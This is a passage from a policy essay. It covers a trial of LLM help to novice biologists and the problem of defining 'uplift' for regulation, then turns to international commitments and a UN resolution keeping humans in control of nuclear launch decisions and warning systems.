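The best public evidence on practical work comes from a trial that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026. Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to work with AI models and the internet, and 76 to work with the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on five tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had a well-equipped laboratory and safety training, but no instructions. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a participant was in.

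Three of the five tasks formed the core sequence: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus carrying a harmless marker gene. Four people with AI (5.2 percent) completed all three, compared with five people without it (6.6 percent). The difference is not statistically significant, and the results are compatible with people with AI being anywhere from about a quarter as likely to 2.6 times as likely to succeed as people without it.

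The AI group did somewhat better on other measures. They got further in 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In the cell-growing task, 69 percent succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the others, though chance could explain that gap too. Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

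The researchers had expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to complete the core sequence, but few participants did. With so few successes, a trial of this size would have detected a doubling of the odds only about a third of the time. The result is therefore good evidence against a very large effect of these models on these people, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

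Later models might remove only some of the participants' difficulties. The AI systems often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, which hurt people's results in the assembly task. Better models can make fewer such errors, and Hong and colleagues mention specialised biology systems that already did. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because it is easier to copy a hand movement from a video than from text, so better text alone might not help much with hand technique. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work for the model to examine, so some of them were not using what the systems could already do.

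The trial's tasks were easier than an attacker's work in some ways, because the laboratory supplied the equipment and materials and nobody had to join the separate tasks into one project. They were harder in others, because participants could not study at home or ask a friend. The models ran without the filters that companies use to block dangerous answers, so refusals did not cause the small effect. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case for frontier models. By December 2026 the systems tested were more than a year old. The trial also did not test people with real training, the group that the developers' higher thresholds cover.

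### A comparison without an agreed unit

No text specifies whether a 1.4-fold improvement would be "substantial". Hong and colleagues note that there is no consensus on what counts as meaningful uplift for novices. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, accepts that "meaningful uplift" points to a real danger but says the term lacks the numerical definition regulators need for consistent enforcement.

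Uplift is harder to measure than the other things drafters might limit because it is a comparison. An uplift figure means little unless it specifies who receives the help, what they would have used otherwise, which task they attempt and how success is judged. The same model could make a novice three times as likely to complete a task without helping an expert at all. A higher multiple also doesn't always mean more danger. If help raises a person's chance of success from one in a million to five in a million, the uplift is fivefold, but the danger is still small unless very many people are trying. If it raises a skilled team's chance from 40 to 60 percent, the uplift is only 1.5 times, but many more people could die.

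The baseline for comparison also changes. OpenAI fixed its baseline at 2021 tools, but each year it gets harder to find people who still work with only those tools. Jackson and colleagues expect data on attacks carried out without AI to become scarce as AI becomes part of ordinary work. Regulators would then depend on experiments with recruited volunteers, like the one in Massachusetts, which take months and test models that are out of date by the time the results appear.

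According to Jackson and colleagues, California's law on advanced AI requires developers to assess risks that could contribute to an event causing more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The law sets numbers for the catastrophe but is vague about what counts as contributing to it. The 20/200 figure in Protocol IV has the same weakness, since it measures only the injury.

Jackson and colleagues discuss a more ambitious solution, which is to estimate the probability of each step in an attack, with and without AI, and set the limit on the overall risk. This would at least limit the right thing. But such attacks are rare, so the estimates would rest largely on experts' judgement, and governments that distrust each other would probably not accept each other's experts.

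The dispute over whether red lines are clear enough therefore matters more here than for autonomous replication, where a copy is either running without permission or not. Military value cannot explain the difficulty, because most governments do not want these weapons and none wants terrorists to have them. A workable rule would probably have to regulate conduct. States could require developers to test their models for this kind of help and block dangerous answers, and could make it a crime to build or supply a model for the purpose of making such weapons. The existing conventions would support both measures, but neither measure would do much about a model whose weights are already public.

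### The Biden–Xi statement and the vote at the UN

On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This is a conduct rule that applies however capable the AI is, so nobody has to test a model, define autonomy or count computing operations. The statement is a political promise, however, and created no legal obligation.

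The following year Mexico proposed a resolution on the subject in the General Assembly's First Committee, which approved it by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor*. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the opponents as the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China was not among them, but *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that every nuclear weapon state either opposed the text or abstained.

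The UN General Assembly's 2025 resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* goes well beyond the sentence agreed in Lima. It demands human control and oversight of all the equipment and procedures through which leaders receive information and send orders to their nuclear forces. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that AI will not initiate a decision to use nuclear weapons, and to report voluntarily on how they carry out those policies.

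Britain, France and the United States explained their opposition jointly in France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), complaining that the text does not sufficiently reflect AI's potential benefits. They also repeated their commitment to human control over all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. That commitment is wider than the Biden–Xi statement because it includes the information leaders receive. The three countries therefore voted against a demand that they largely claim to meet already.

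Their complaint about benefits has some merit, since AI that analyses warning data well could help expose a false alarm. But it is a weak reason to vote no, because the resolution allows AI in these systems as long as people control them. The American delegation's objection to a companion resolution on military AI seems closer to the real reason. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, the delegation warned of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". Governments may refuse to let the Assembly demand a commitment that they are willing to make in their own words.

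### Compared with the laser ban

The launch rule resembles Protocol IV in asking states to give up something they hardly want, but it is narrower and much less formal.

| | Protocol IV | Biden–Xi statement | Resolution of December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Use and transfer of one kind of weapon | The decision to use nuclear weapons | All nuclear command, control and communications systems |
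| Legal force | Binding on its parties | None | None |
| Cost to the nuclear powers | Low | Very low | Uncertain, perhaps considerable |
| Exemptions | Ordinary lasers and incidental blinding | None stated | None, but reporting may not harm national security |
| Checks | None | None | Voluntary reports |

The launch rule forbids a single act and leaves everything leading up to it legal, so it doesn't need exemptions like those in the laser ban, where a banned weapon can look like a rangefinder. The two presidents give up little under the rule, since few leaders would want to hand their most important power to a machine. But giving up automation would be a real sacrifice for a government that fears an enemy could kill its leaders before they gave an order. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on launch orders in that case, though by most accounts officers in a bunker had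 to take the last step.

Neither the laser ban nor the rule on AI in nuclear launch decisions provides for inspections, but a violation of the laser ban can leave a burn that an eye doctor recognises. Evidence of how a government decided on a nuclear launch would be inside its most secret computer systems, and few people would be able to investigate after a launch. Participants at The Future Society's meeting proposed banning any AI system capable of triggering a launch by itself. An inspector could in principle check compliance beforehand by looking at what the system is connected to, but no nuclear power is likely to give a rival's inspectors that access.

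### What a rule about the decision leaves out

Suppose a country's warning satellites detect heat from what may be missile launches. One AI system classifies the missiles as real, another estimates what the enemy intends, and a third ranks the possible responses. The president has a few minutes to choose and picks the first option on the list. The government kept the promise made in Lima because a human made the decision, but almost everything the president knew came from machines.

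Mexican diplomat Braulio Fausto raised this problem at a forum in New York in November 2026. He warned that fast AI analysis could leave less time to deliberate in a crisis and fewer chances to calm it (Karim, 2026, *Experts Warn Against AI Risks*). He accepted that AI might also identify threats more accurately. Robin Geiss, who heads the UN's disarmament research institute, told reporters in October that AI was spreading into early warning and reconnaissance. ETV Bharat's *New UN Initiative Will Aim To Tackle The Military Uses Of AI* (2026) quotes him as saying it is "quite difficult to say at which point we're actually really losing control".

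In 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that five American missiles were in flight. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, doubted that the United States would start a war with so few and correctly reported a false alarm. A rule requiring humans to make the final launch decision would not have protected his role, because he was only passing on information. If software had assessed the signal instead and reported it as confirmed, Soviet leaders would still have made the decision, but on worse evidence.

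The resolution addresses this part of the problem, with the Assembly expressing concern about shorter response times, misleading outputs and people's tendency to trust machines. Its demand for "control and oversight" is harder to apply here, because for a warning system the phrase could mean anything from checking each alert to approving the software once. The London participants pointed out that outsiders can hardly tell whether a person is reviewing a machine's recommendation or simply approving it.

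More governments have since endorsed the narrow principle. India told the First Committee in October 2026 that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to The Tribune's *At UN, India says decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with humans, not AI*. With the United States, China, Britain and France, at least five of the nine nuclear-armed states have now endorsed it.

On 19 November Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The three leaders set no time frame and made no arms-control commitments, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026). If the dialogue takes place, adding Russia to the 2024 promise would be one of its easier goals. An agreement on warning systems would be worth more, but each government would have to tell the others something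 about how its own system works.
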